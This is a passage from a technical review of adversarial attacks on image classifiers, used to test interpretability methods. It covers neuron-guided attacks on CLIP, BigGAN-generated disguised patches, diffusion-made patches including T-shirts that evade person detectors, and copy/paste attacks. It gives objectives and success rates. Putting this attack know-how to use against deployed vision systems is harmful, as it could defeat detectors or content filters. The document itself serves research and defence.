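In the third step, a word's score rises when a neuron that pushes towards the target gives the word a positive weight, or when a neuron that pushes away gives it a negative weight. For example, a neuron that pushes towards the target with strength 0.5 and gives "elephant" a weight of 0.4 adds 0.2 to the word's score. A neuron that pushes away with strength 0.3 and gives "elephant" a weight of −0.2 adds another 0.06.

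The researchers tested five pairs of classes, with 100 generated images per run and three runs per pair. They manually removed images that contained the target object or lacked the source object. They also ran three baselines: 100 random neurons, neuron descriptions based on switching neurons off (the indirect effect), and the words whose CLIP vectors lie closest to $v$. The table gives the average number of images per 100 that fooled CLIP.

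| Source → target | Random neurons | Indirect effect | Similar words | Second-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Averaged over the five pairs, the method fools CLIP with almost 10 images in 100, compared with about 2 for each of the two better baselines. The advantage over similar words is clear for "dog" to "deer" and "ship" to "truck", but for "bird" and "frog" it is smaller than the variation between runs. The rates are low, especially since CLIP had only two classes to choose from. They can't be compared directly with the rates for atlas patches, which had to produce one particular class out of 1,000 on real photographs.

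The comparison with the indirect effect is the most informative. Both versions use the same pipeline and differ only in how they interpret the neurons, so the gap between their results measures which interpretation is more useful. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest using their attack to compare interpretations in this way. There is no baseline in which a person or a language model proposes confusing scenes without access to CLIP. Anyone asked to make a dog pass for a deer might think of putting it in a forest, and such a baseline would show how often that works.

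Some failures are unrelated to the interpretation. The language model may leave the source class out of its description, or the image generator may drop an important object. Other failures can occur because the method treats each neuron on its own, even though neurons affect one another. A neuron that would push the output in the desired direction may not fire when another concept is present in the same image.

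### Features in place of neurons

Features learned by sparse autoencoders are an alternative to single neurons. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains the method for vision transformers. A small second network learns to rewrite each activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. Each entry in the list is a "feature", which ideally stands for a single concept even where the neurons mix several.

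An attacker could try the same method with features instead of neurons, but the single-neuron attacks mostly relied on one neuron responding to unrelated things. If a feature really detects only igloos, the attacker can't learn anything about clean rooms from its description. The attacker would have to look for two features whose directions overlap. If the cosine between them is 0.3, an object that activates the first at strength 10 also adds 3 along the direction of the second.

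Networks have such overlaps when they store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.99 between the number of features per dimension and vulnerability to attack in small artificial models. This relationship may not hold for a real classifier.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, expanding 768 numbers into 49,152 features, to see which features ordinary adversarial perturbations change. It does not use the features to design new images. The experimenters first confirmed that CLIP still misclassified most of the attacked images after the autoencoder's reconstruction.

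*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses the features to defend models that take both images and text. The method measures how much more active each feature is, on average, for attacked images than for clean ones, then monitors the features with the largest difference to detect new attacks. Nobody needs to know what a feature means to select it this way, so even a detector that works well would not show that people can identify an attack by interpreting the features.

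## How do robust feature-level adversaries work, and how well do they attack?

The neuron-based methods start with a description and produce an image that may or may not fool the network. Casper and colleagues reversed this order in a 2021 paper that appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022. They first optimize a patch to fool the classifier, as Brown and colleagues did, and then interpret what it shows. They use an image generator to produce the patch so that people can describe it.

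The idea has precedents in nature. Some butterflies have false eyes on their wings that startle predators, and people can easily identify the misleading feature. Casper and colleagues also show a ResNet50 labelling a photograph of a mimic octopus as a sea snake, the animal whose markings the octopus was imitating. Other researchers had already used generators to attack classifiers, but mostly with small networks and simple datasets such as handwritten digits or faces. Casper and colleagues were the first to work with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and to aim to learn about the classifier from the attacks.

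### Drawing the patch with a generator

The generator comes from BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has two parts that are trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as generated or real. BigGAN's generator also takes a class as input, such as crane or teapot, and produces an image of that class. It is made up of a series of blocks, and the activations that one block passes to the next are called latents.

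The attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the latents of one block of the generator. Training follows the same loop as for Brown's patch, with a random photograph, position and transformation at each step. But the generator produces the patch using the current $\delta$, and backpropagation continues through the generator to adjust $\delta$ instead of the pixels. The weights of the classifier and the generator stay fixed.

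Casper and colleagues found that slightly perturbing the generator's inputs as well improved the results. The full objective is

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a source image, $t$ a transformation, $l$ a position, $A$ the function that produces the attacked image, $C$ the classifier and $y_{\text{targ}}$ the target class. The cross-entropy loss $L_{\text{x-ent}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the target class. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.1 when it is 90%. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing the log-probability in Brown's patch formula, so the attacking half of the objective isn't new. The new half is a second loss, $L_{\text{reg}}$, for the patch's appearance:

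$$L_{\text{reg}}(a) = \lambda_1\, TV(a) + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{logistic}}\big[D(P(a))\big] + \lambda_3\, H\big[C'(P(a))\big] - \lambda_4\, L_{\text{x-ent}}\big[C'(P(a)),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big]$$

Here $a$ is the attacked image, and $P(a)$ is the patch cut out of it and enlarged to full image size. The weights $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$ set how much each term counts.

- **Smoothness.** $TV$ is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It works like the frequency penalties in feature visualization.
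- **Realism.** $D$ is BigGAN's discriminator. Its term is small when the discriminator takes the patch for a real photograph.
- **Resemblance to some class.** $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities from an auxiliary classifier $C'$, a measure of how spread out they are. With three classes, probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% have an entropy of about 0.39, while equal thirds have an entropy of 1.10. A low value means that the patch clearly looks like one thing, but the formula leaves open what that thing is.
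- **Non-resemblance to the target.** The minus sign turns the cross-entropy loss around, so the total falls when $C'$ gives the target class a low probability.

Attacks that use only the smoothness term are called "basic". The other three terms produce disguised patches. For the auxiliary classifier, Casper and colleagues used ResNet50s trained on attacked images as well as ordinary ones (adversarial training). They found that this made the patches easier to interpret, which fits earlier evidence that adversarially trained networks learn more interpretable features.

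The attack and the disguise place conflicting demands on the patch. The network under attack should output the target class when the patch is a small part of a scene, but the auxiliary classifier should output another class when the patch fills the whole image. A patch can meet both demands by showing a natural feature that the network misclassifies in context, which is what the researchers want to find. It can also meet them by looking different at different sizes.

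### Four ways to insert a feature

The paper describes four attacks that differ in what the optimizer can change. In the table, a "channel" is the output of one neuron at all positions in a layer.

| Attack | What changes | Size limit |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A square picture from the generator covers part of another image | 1/16 of the image |
| Region | A learned block replaces a square of positions in a generator layer, across all channels | 1/8 of the latent |
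| Generalized patch | The part of a picture that a region attack altered most, cut out and pasted elsewhere | 1/8, as for the region attack |
| Channel | Some channels of a generator layer change at every position | 1/4 of the latent |

A patch that covers a sixteenth of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph is 56 by 56 pixels. While training these patches, the researchers applied random rotations, blur, noise, and changes of perspective and colour to imitate the conditions in which someone might photograph them.

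A region attack changes the generator's latents partway through generation, and the remaining blocks then blend the new feature into the picture. This should look less like a sticker, but the attack needs a generated source image, because an ordinary photograph has no latents to change. To make a generalized patch, the program compares the generated picture before and after the region attack, smooths the differences and keeps the 10% of pixels that changed most. The resulting cut-out can have any shape, and the attacker can paste it onto any photograph. Both attacks use another penalty to keep the altered picture close to the original according to LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look.

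Channel attacks mainly change textures. They easily fooled the network on a single image, but Casper and colleagues had difficulty making universal channel attacks, so they settled for class-universal ones, using generated images as the sources. Of the other attack types, patches generally worked best, and most of the measurements are for patches.

### Did the generator make the attack stronger?

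To find out which parts of the method matter, Casper and colleagues compared seven variants against a ResNet50:

- the full method, with the generator and all three disguise terms;
- four variants that each leave out one part, namely the generator, the realism term, the entropy term or the non-resemblance term;
- a variant with the generator but without any disguise terms;
- a pixel-level variant with neither the generator nor the disguise terms, which they treat as equivalent to Brown's method.

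For each variant, they made universal patches for random target classes until they had 250 disguised ones, using the ResNet50 itself to test whether each patch was disguised. They then pasted each patch into 100 source images and averaged the network's confidence in the target class.

The pixel-level variant was the least effective at raising that confidence, and only two variants were successfully disguised less often. Some of the other variants also did worse than another variant on both measures. Among the rest, stronger attacks were less well disguised, and an attacker can adjust this balance through the weights $\lambda$. Results varied widely between patches of the same variant, which the paper attributes largely to the random choice of target class.

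The comparison does not show that patches from a generator are stronger than pixel-level patches in general, mainly because it screens patches for disguise. A pixel-level patch is free to look like its target, and the patches that do so most clearly are probably among the most effective, since a patch that the network labels "toaster" at full size should also push it towards "toaster" from a corner of an image. The screening discards those patches. The attack by Brown and his co-authors does not need disguise, so the comparison tests it on a task its objective was not designed for.

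All variants, including the pixel-level one, started from an image made by the generator. Some of the finished pixel-level patches still faintly resembled the object they started from, which probably helped them pass the disguise test. All variants also used the same smoothness penalty and random transformations. Keeping these things equal is the right way to isolate the effect of each component, but it doesn't show how well a pixel-level patch would do if its training were tuned separately. The result does support the narrower claim that an attacker who wants a small, disguised, universal patch for ImageNet should use a generator.

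Mean confidence also doesn't show how often a patch succeeds. A patch with a mean of 0.5 may produce a confidence of 0.5 on every image, or 1 on half of them and 0 on the others. The paper treats the share of patches with a mean above 0.5 as a lower bound on the success rate, but the success rate across individual images can be lower. If every patch produced a confidence of 1 on 51 of 100 images and 0 on the other 49, that share would be 100% and the success rate 51%. These patches are therefore hard to compare with the atlas patches, for which Carter and colleagues counted changed labels.

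In two baseline tests, ordinary pictures of the target class had little effect as patches of this size. When the researchers shrank natural photographs of the class and used them as patches, the mean target confidence was 0.0024. With random crops from the centre of such photographs, it was 0.0018. A network that spread its confidence evenly over 1,000 classes would give each one 0.001. The optimized patches must therefore contain something more effective than an average picture of the target, although a picture selected for its effect could do much better than the average.

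### How realistic do the patches look?

Neither attack strength nor the disguise test measures whether a person would find the patch realistic. As a proxy for human judgement, Casper and colleagues showed the patches to a second network, Inception-v3, and recorded its confidence in the class each patch was disguised as. The full method and the variant without the realism term scored best, so the discriminator behind that term seems to add little to what the generator and the other terms already provide. The researchers' own impression, however, was that the full method gave the best disguises.

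Inception-v3 is a convolutional network trained on the same photographs as the ResNet50, so it may share some of the ResNet50's errors. A pattern that both networks confidently label "crane" might not look like a crane to a person. Asking people to name what they saw would have tested this directly.

### Printed patches, other networks and retraining

To test the attack in the physical world, the group made 100 more patches with the full method and printed the ten with the highest mean target confidence. They photographed each patch beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack, a toaster and a pair of sunglasses. The network had correctly classified photographs of all nine objects without a patch. Across the 90 photographs with a patch, the mean target confidence was 0.312 (standard deviation 0.318), more than half the mean for the digital versions.

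With a spread that large, some photographs must have given confidences close to zero and others very high ones. The 90 results are not independent, because each patch appears nine times and each object ten times. The ten patches were also the best of a hundred, so the figures show what an attacker can achieve after selection, not how well a typical patch works. That may be enough for an attacker, who can print one good patch many times.

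The attacks described so far are white-box attacks, which require access to the network's weights. A black-box attacker lacks that access and hopes that a patch trained on other networks will transfer. Casper and colleagues trained patches against a group of networks that included AlexNet, VGG19, Inception-v3, DenseNet121 and a vision transformer, then tried them on the ResNet50. Many failed, but a sizable fraction reached a mean target confidence above 0.1, which is a hundred times what an even split across the classes would give but usually too little to change the label. The group also included two adversarially trained ResNet50s, which share the victim's architecture, so transfer to an architecture outside the group could be harder.

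The last of these experiments tested a defence. For each of five pairs of similar classes, the researchers built a dataset of 1,024 images, split evenly between the two classes and between attacked and clean images. Without that balance, the network could have learned to treat the presence of a patch as a clue to the class. They trained the network on these images as a two-way classifier, and its accuracy rose by an average of 42 percentage points across the five pairs and three kinds of attack. The average gain was 60 points for patches, 33 for channel attacks and 32 for region attacks. Carter and colleagues had attacked three of the five pairs with atlas patches.

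The reported gains probably cover only the attacked images. For patches on snorkels and scuba divers the gain was 69 points, so the initial accuracy was at most 31%. Half of the images were clean, and a network that classified those correctly would have started at 50% or better. The gains show that the network can learn to resist the kind of patch it trained on, but an attacker could optimize new patches against the retrained network, and the gains don't measure how well those would work.

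### The crane that resembles a pufferfish

One of the printed patches was disguised as a crane (the bird) and had "pufferfish" as its target. At full size it looks like a crane, and the network classifies it as one. But Casper and colleagues noticed that its colouring and patterning also resemble a pufferfish. When the patch shrinks to a sixteenth of a photograph, the fine details of the crane may fade and the pufferfish colours may stand out. They suggest that the attack may be exploiting a bias related to size. The objective allows this because it evaluates the disguise at full size and the attack at a small size.

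If the small patch looks like a pufferfish, the network's classification is an understandable response to an ambiguous picture, and it is not evidence that cranes and pufferfish share a feature inside the network. Casper and colleagues accept this in principle, writing that a patch which resembles its target is "arguably not adversarial", but they say the disguise is generally much more prominent than the target. They also note that pufferfish features are much easier to find for someone who has been told to look for them, and that any attack with so many simultaneous goals will need some screening.

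The second of those arguments could be tested. Researchers could shrink the patches to the size at which they attack, show them to people who don't know the targets, and ask what they see. If most people answered "crane", the disguise would work on people. Researchers could also give the network the shrunken patch on a plain background. If the network still classified it as a pufferfish, the patch's size would explain the error without the rest of the scene.

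Requiring attacks to have more properties at once made them weaker and slower to train, and meant more screening to find good examples. According to the paper's code page, success varies and users should always run multiple trials. According to the paper, the quality and efficiency of the generator ultimately limit the method, and later work should use better generators.

### Replacing the GAN with a diffusion model

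Diffusion models soon provided better image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open model of this kind, works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and then decodes the result into pixels. In *ScoreAdv*, Huang and Tang (2025) make the usual criticisms of GANs, that they train unstably, produce poorer images and tend to repeat a few kinds of output.

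Several successors make patches for purposes other than classification. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, search a diffusion model's latent space for patches that look less suspicious, and report a "visual subjectivity score" of 87.3%. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) is closer to the BigGAN attack in design. It adds a learned vector to the latent of a diffusion model whose weights stay fixed, and uses the decoded image as a patch against a face-matching system.

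Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024), in *BadPatch*, make T-shirt patches that hide the wearer from person detectors. The attacker chooses a picture, and the program works backwards to a half-noised latent that reproduces it. The program then perturbs that latent within a fixed limit and runs the remaining 25 denoising steps. Starting halfway keeps the picture recognizable, whereas running all 50 steps often destroyed its meaning. They report that the patches perform about as well as the best unnatural-looking ones. They also published 1,131 photographs of people wearing or showing nine designs.

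This change suits an attacker but removes much of what made the BigGAN patches informative. In the BigGAN attack, the disguise came from training, so it could hint at what the classifier confuses with the target. In *BadPatch*, the visible content comes from the attacker's own picture, so if a shirt with a cartoon dog on it hides its wearer from a detector, the resemblance to a dog may not be the reason.

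The most detailed measurements on ImageNet come from Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*. Their method generates a whole image instead of a patch, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. At each step the model estimates the noise in the current image $x_t$, and the attack adjusts that estimate:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_{y} + \mu\,\rho\, v_{y \cap \tilde{y}} - s\,\beta(t)\, g$$

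The model's unprompted estimate is $\epsilon(x_t)$. The vector $v_y$ is the change in this estimate when a prompt names the true class, and $v_{y \cap \tilde{y}}$ is the change when a prompt names both classes, such as "banana and burger". The vector $g$ is the direction that most increases the classifier's probability for the target class, and $\beta(t)$ is the noise level. The numbers $\omega$, $\rho$ and $s$ set the strength of each influence, and $\mu$ sets how far the image moves from the true class towards a mixture of the two classes. To find $g$, the program averages the classifier's logits over several transformed copies of the image, which suppresses hidden pixel patterns.

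The attack thus deliberately mixes in features of the target class, which the BigGAN attack's fourth term is meant to keep out. Collins and colleagues justify this by noting that unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong often contain elements of the wrong class. They generated 2,000 images per experiment, and each image took about 103 seconds. The table shows how often networks misclassified images made with a ResNet50's gradients. The right-hand column averages the paper's figures for eight other networks.

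| Attack | ResNet50 | Eight other networks |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Small pixel-level perturbation (PGD) | 99.4% | 7.3% |
| Diffusion with classifier guidance only, random target | 99.6% | 31.4% |
| NatADiff, random target | 96.9% | 51.8% |
| NatADiff, target similar to the true class | 99.3% | 64.3% |

About half of the NatADiff images with random targets also fool networks that the attacker never used, but the fair baseline is probably much higher than the 5.7% error rate on ordinary photographs. According to Collins and colleagues, guidance from the classifier alone changes the generated image so little that it amounts to a small pixel-level perturbation. Such perturbations hardly transfer, yet other networks misclassified 31.4% of the images made this way. The most likely explanation is that they would have misclassified many of the generated images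 without any attack. The prompts are bare class names, and some are ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one class called "crane" for the bird and another for the machine.

The crane and pufferfish problem is also worse here. When an attempt fails, the program raises $\mu$ and $s$ and tries again, adding more of the target class to the image until the classifier outputs that class. If the final image shows both a burger and a banana, "banana" is a defensible answer, and it would not be surprising if other networks gave it too. Collins and colleagues intend the images to still look like the true class to people, but they concede that for one large vision transformer, visible flaws in the images inflated the success rate of attacks with random targets. People would have to label the images without knowing the true or target class to show whether the networks are making the same mistake or giving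 a reasonable label.

Other diffusion work on ImageNet reports fewer measurements. *Adv-TGD* (2026), a text-guided attack on face recognition, extends its method to a ResNet50 but shows only example images. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) is closer to the original purpose. It trains Stable Diffusion on a few images with features that classifiers wrongly treat as evidence for a class, to generate more such images. The new images misled several classifiers. But the method needs examples of the error, so it supplies test images only for known flaws.

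*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry called FEUD, short for Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion. Entrants tried to help people recognize triggers, the input features that set off flaws the organizers had deliberately trained into a network. FEUD first optimizes a pixel-level patch, with penalties that keep it from resembling the target class. CLIP then captions the patch, and a diffusion model redraws it to fit the caption. The organizers judged FEUD's images the most realistic in the competition, but the entry that set a new record for helping people identify the triggers used a fine-tuned BigGAN. Because FEUD redraws the patch after optimizing it, a wrong caption can produce a convincing picture of something that has no effect on the classifier.

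## Does a successful attack show that the interpretation behind it is right?

The crane patch that resembled a pufferfish illustrates a difficulty with every optimized picture. A colour patch of 56 by 56 pixels consists of 9,408 numbers, which a person sums up in a few words, such as "coloured balls". The optimizer adjusted all of them to fool the network, and nothing in its objective requires the effect to come from the part that a person notices. The network may be fooled by the balls, the texture of their surface or a faint pattern in the background. BigGAN might also draw balls only because they are an easy way for it to produce a certain contrast of colours.

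Casper and colleagues call such unnoticed causes "hidden motifs", and they designed a test to address them.

### Replacing the patch with a real object

Their test turns the description into a prediction:

1. Choose a source class and a target class, and optimize several patches that work on any photograph of the source class. For this step they used the basic attacks, without the disguise terms.
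2. Look through the patches for something that resembles a natural object, and state a hypothesis in words. For bees and flies, the hypothesis was that the network takes a bee together with colourful balls for a fly.
3. Find an ordinary picture of an object that fits the words, and paste it into photographs of the source class.
4. Run the results through the network and see whether it outputs the target class.

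A traffic light fits the words "colourful balls". In the paper's main example, the ResNet50 classifies a photograph as a bee with 55% confidence, but as a fly with 97% confidence after a traffic light is pasted in.

The network was initially unsure about this bee, but the traffic light still had a large effect. Before the change, "fly" had a probability of at most 45%, or at most 0.8 times that of "bee". Afterwards, "bee" had at most 3%, so "fly" was at least 32 times as probable. The traffic light therefore multiplied the ratio by at least about 40, which corresponds to a change of at least 3.7 in the difference between the two logits.

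The second example uses two classes that are harder to tell apart, Indian and African elephants. The optimized features suggested the colour blue, and pasting a blue object into a photograph of an Indian elephant could make the network output "African elephant". Most people would not have guessed this from knowing about elephants, so the patches did help in finding the attack.

The test answers one version of the hidden-pattern objection. Nobody optimized the pixels of the traffic light, so a pattern that only an optimizer would produce can't explain its effect. But the picture also has a dark housing and straight vertical edges, and either might cause the effect. Two more tests would help settle this. If "colourful balls" is the right interpretation, billiard balls should also make the network classify bees as flies, and a traffic light in shades of grey should not.

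In the 2022 follow-up, Casper and colleagues list this ambiguity as one way their automated search can fail. For an attack from one dog breed, the redbone, to another, the vizsla, the search returned a coherent set of pictures. Several showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and the researchers could not tell by looking which of these features mattered.

### Six photographs out of fifty

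For each pair of classes, the 2021 paper shows the six photographs, out of 50 from the source class, in which the pasted object most increased the model's confidence in the target class. The average confidences printed with them cover only those six. Casper and colleagues also allowed themselves up to ten natural patches per attack. They disclose all of this, and the limit of ten at least keeps the search small, but the selection weakens the inference in two ways.

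First, the six largest changes out of 50 would look impressive even for a useless object. If an object raised the target's confidence in half of the photographs and lowered it in the other half, the top six would all show increases. The paper describes the attacks as class-universal, and supporting that claim would take the results for all 50 photographs.

Trying ten patches also makes an accidental success more likely. Suppose an irrelevant object changes the label to "fly" in 5% of bee photographs, just by covering part of the bee. One such object has about a 4% chance of succeeding on six or more photographs out of 50. With ten irrelevant objects, the chance that at least one does so is about 32%, if the results are independent. Ten pictures of traffic lights would be ten attempts to confirm one hypothesis, but if the patches showed ten different objects, the researchers might have settled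 on the hypothesis only after seeing which object worked.

This kind of selection doesn't mean the bee result was due to chance. A shift of 3.7 in the logit gap is large for an object that covers only part of the picture, though the paper has no control like the atlas work's noise patches to measure how much of the shift comes from covering the picture. The follow-up reports success rates over all the source photographs and adds a control with pictures of the target class, so selection and missing controls are mainly problems for the attacks designed by hand.

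Allowing several attempts also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If one picture of a traffic light fails, its lamps may be too dim or too small, so the experimenter can reasonably try another. Failures would count against the interpretation if the experimenter fixed the number of pictures and photographs in advance and counted every result.

The 2021 paper also includes attacks that, according to the follow-up, did not cause the intended error. They start from photographs of traffic lights and aim for "fly", and the 2021 paper did not claim that they were necessarily adversarial. It included them because the optimized patches for traffic lights look different from those for bees, although the target is the same. This is evidence that the patches depend on the photographs they are placed in.

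### The comparison with class impressions

The more complicated method adds little if feature visualization alone would have revealed the traffic light. To check this, Casper and colleagues used Lucent, a version of the Lucid toolkit, to make *class impressions*, which are feature visualizations optimized for a class's output, for the same pairs of classes. They looked at six images per class and found limited evidence of anything like a traffic light in those for "fly". The images for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant".

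They attribute this to what each method takes into account. A class impression shows what is typical of the target class, whatever the source image contains. Two species of elephant share most of their features, so their class impressions show much the same things. A patch trained on photographs of Indian elephants, by contrast, has to add whatever would make the model assign those photographs to the other class.

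The difference between the two objectives may be another reason. A class impression maximizes only the target's logit, while a patch maximizes the target's probability, which also rises when the source class's logit falls. Suppose a blue object raises the "African elephant" logit by 0.2 and lowers the "Indian elephant" logit by 1.5. The difference between the logits changes by 1.7, which multiplies the ratio of the probabilities by about 5.5. The class impression's objective rises by only 0.2, so the optimizer will fill the image with ears and tusks instead. The paper reports confidences, not logits, so it is unknown whether blue works by lowering the source class's logit.

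The comparison favours the new method in several ways. The researchers who proposed the method judged the images themselves, by eye, knowing which object they were looking for. They also used only pairs for which they already had patches to show, so the comparison could hardly include a pair where class impressions suggest a good object and the patches don't. The images also differ in more than their objective, because a generator produced the patches but not Lucent's images.

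Class impressions were also not the strongest method available for comparison. The baseline was only "inspired by" the work of Carter and colleagues, and it leaves out their comparison view, which separates shared features from those that favour one class. A fairer test would show both kinds of picture to people who don't know the answers, ask each person for ten objects to paste, and count the successes.

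Casper and colleagues concede that feature visualization would work as well for features that need no particular context. Their patches for "barbershop" show the stripes of a barber's pole, which is a sensible association, while those for "bikini" show a particular type of skin, an association they consider harmful.

### Do people read these pictures correctly?

Every attack in this family that starts from a picture depends on a person interpreting that picture correctly. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people do this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using channels of InceptionV1, the network the atlas was made from. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The reference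 images were either feature visualizations or ordinary photographs.

A second experiment comes closer to designing an attack. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two versions of it, each with a grey or coloured square in a different place. In one version the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants recruited online had to say which version activated the channel more, which requires knowing which part of the photograph activates it.

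The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Feature visualizations | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment (10 people) | 82 | 92 | close to 50 |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment (23 people) | 72 | 91 | |
| The same, with a single strongly activating reference | about 65 | 73 | |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 67 | 66–67 | 60 |

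Feature visualizations help, but photographs helped at least as much in both studies. In the first study, neither expertise nor using channels that researchers had picked for being easy to interpret made a significant difference. The row for a single reference is the most relevant to activation atlases, which show one icon per cell and no photographs. However, atlas icons stand for combinations of neurons, while the experiment used single channels.

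The results with covered photographs are less encouraging. Zimmermann and colleagues found that simple rules, such as always choosing the version in which the main object remains visible, reached 63% without any references. Feature visualizations added only about four points. Participants who saw them should have done clearly better if, as is often claimed, these pictures isolate the cause of an activation while photographs mix it with whatever else appears. Covering part of an image differs from pasting something in, but both require a person to predict how a change to the image will affect the network.

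Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, question whether feature visualizations are accurate even when people read them correctly. They first built a network whose feature visualizations mislead people. A small added classifier detects whether the input is a photograph or a feature visualization in progress, and the network switches its behaviour accordingly. This let them make the visualizations show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

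Ordinary networks contain no such trick, so they also checked an unmodified InceptionV1. They compared the activations from a visualization of a class with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two-thirds of the network's layers, the visualizations scored close to 0, so the network processed a visualization of "cat" and a photograph of a cat about as differently as it would photographs of a cat and a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. These were visualizations of output classes, the same kind of picture as a class impression, so the result casts doubt on the baseline in the comparison above. It doesn't directly test atlas icons or BigGAN patches. The same measurement could help with the hidden-pattern objection, since it would be reassuring if the "coloured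 balls" patches and real traffic lights activated the same neurons.

Even a perfect feature visualization shows only the input that activates a neuron most, which reveals little about how the neuron responds to other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues prove that it can't guarantee accurate predictions of those responses. For any rule that predicts a neuron's response from its most and least activating inputs, some network is consistent with those inputs but makes the rule wrong by at least half of the neuron's range, so in the worst case the rule does no better than always guessing the midpoint. A particular visualization may still be a good guide. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore but not to confirm. The copy/paste test uses it this way, since the visualization suggests a hypothesis and pasting the object into an image tests it.

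More recent work has changed how researchers make the pictures and how they test people's understanding. Görgün and colleagues adjust the image until the activations inside the network have a similar distribution to those from a set of real photographs, instead of maximizing an activation. For an output class, the photographs are of that class. This method removes many of the repeated patterns, but it may make the pictures less useful to an attacker. Photographs of flies rarely contain traffic lights, so a picture made to match them is unlikely to show a traffic light.

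Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the feature. People should have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could still use the weakly activating references to rule out one answer. The 82% in the table may therefore overstate how well people understood the channels, though the advantage of photographs over visualizations is harder to explain by this flaw.

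In their own experiments, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected a feature to appear, or described the feature in words and rated their confidence. The analysis covers 377 people and features from six vision transformers. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, at 3.68 on a five-point scale. But they were worst at locating those features, scoring 71, where 50 is chance, compared with 86 for a conventional model of the same size. Their descriptions of DINOv2's features also agreed least with one another. Participants saw photographs and heat maps as well as a visualization, so the visualizations alone can't explain these results. A person's confidence in a description such as "colourful balls", written after looking at a set of patches, is therefore poor evidence that the description is right.

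### From an association to a mechanism, or to a rate of error

A copy/paste attack that succeeds on a fair sample of photographs shows only that adding the object to pictures of that kind moves the network towards the target class. For example, adding a traffic light to a photograph of a bee can make the ResNet50 classify it as a fly, but nobody has shown that the network classifies traffic lights on their own as flies.

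Several mechanisms would produce the same result. The traffic light might activate a feature that the network uses to recognize flies, such as one for large, shiny compound eyes. It might also suppress a feature that supports "bee", or hide the bee's stripes. A developer who wants to repair the network needs to know which mechanism caused the error. They could start by recording the "fly" and "bee" logits with the traffic light, with a plain square of the same size, and with neither. Switching off the neurons that respond most to the traffic light would show whether the error depends on them.

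The attack is also little help in estimating how often the network will make this mistake in use. That depends on how often bees and traffic lights appear together, and on whether a traffic light in the background has the same effect as a cut-out pasted on top. If one bee photograph in 10,000 contained a traffic light and a tenth of those led to an error, this flaw would affect one photograph in 100,000. Such an estimate no longer applies when someone has a reason to create the combination. Casper and colleagues cite a case in which people inserted smaller images into pornographic pictures to get them past automatic filters. For that purpose, a combination is equally useful whether or not it occurs naturally.

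## How can the search for copy/paste attacks be automated?

ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 999,000 pairs of source and target classes. To design a copy/paste attack for one pair, a person has to study patches, guess what matters in them and try out pictures. In 2022, Casper and colleagues knew of only nine such attacks that had worked on ImageNet networks. Their program SNAFUE automates most of this work, but a person still chooses the two classes and normally interprets the ten pictures it returns.

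### From synthetic patches to natural images

SNAFUE relies on the assumption that a natural image may fool the network if it activates the same neurons as a synthetic patch that already does. The network under attack was a ResNet18. For each pair of classes, the program does the following:

1. Train 30 patches with the BigGAN method to turn the source class into the target class, and keep the ten that work best.
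2. Run these ten patches and 265,457 natural images through the network. For each, record the activations of the penultimate layer, which in a ResNet18 is a list of 512 numbers.
3. Weight the patches' lists so that consistent neurons and successful patches count for more.
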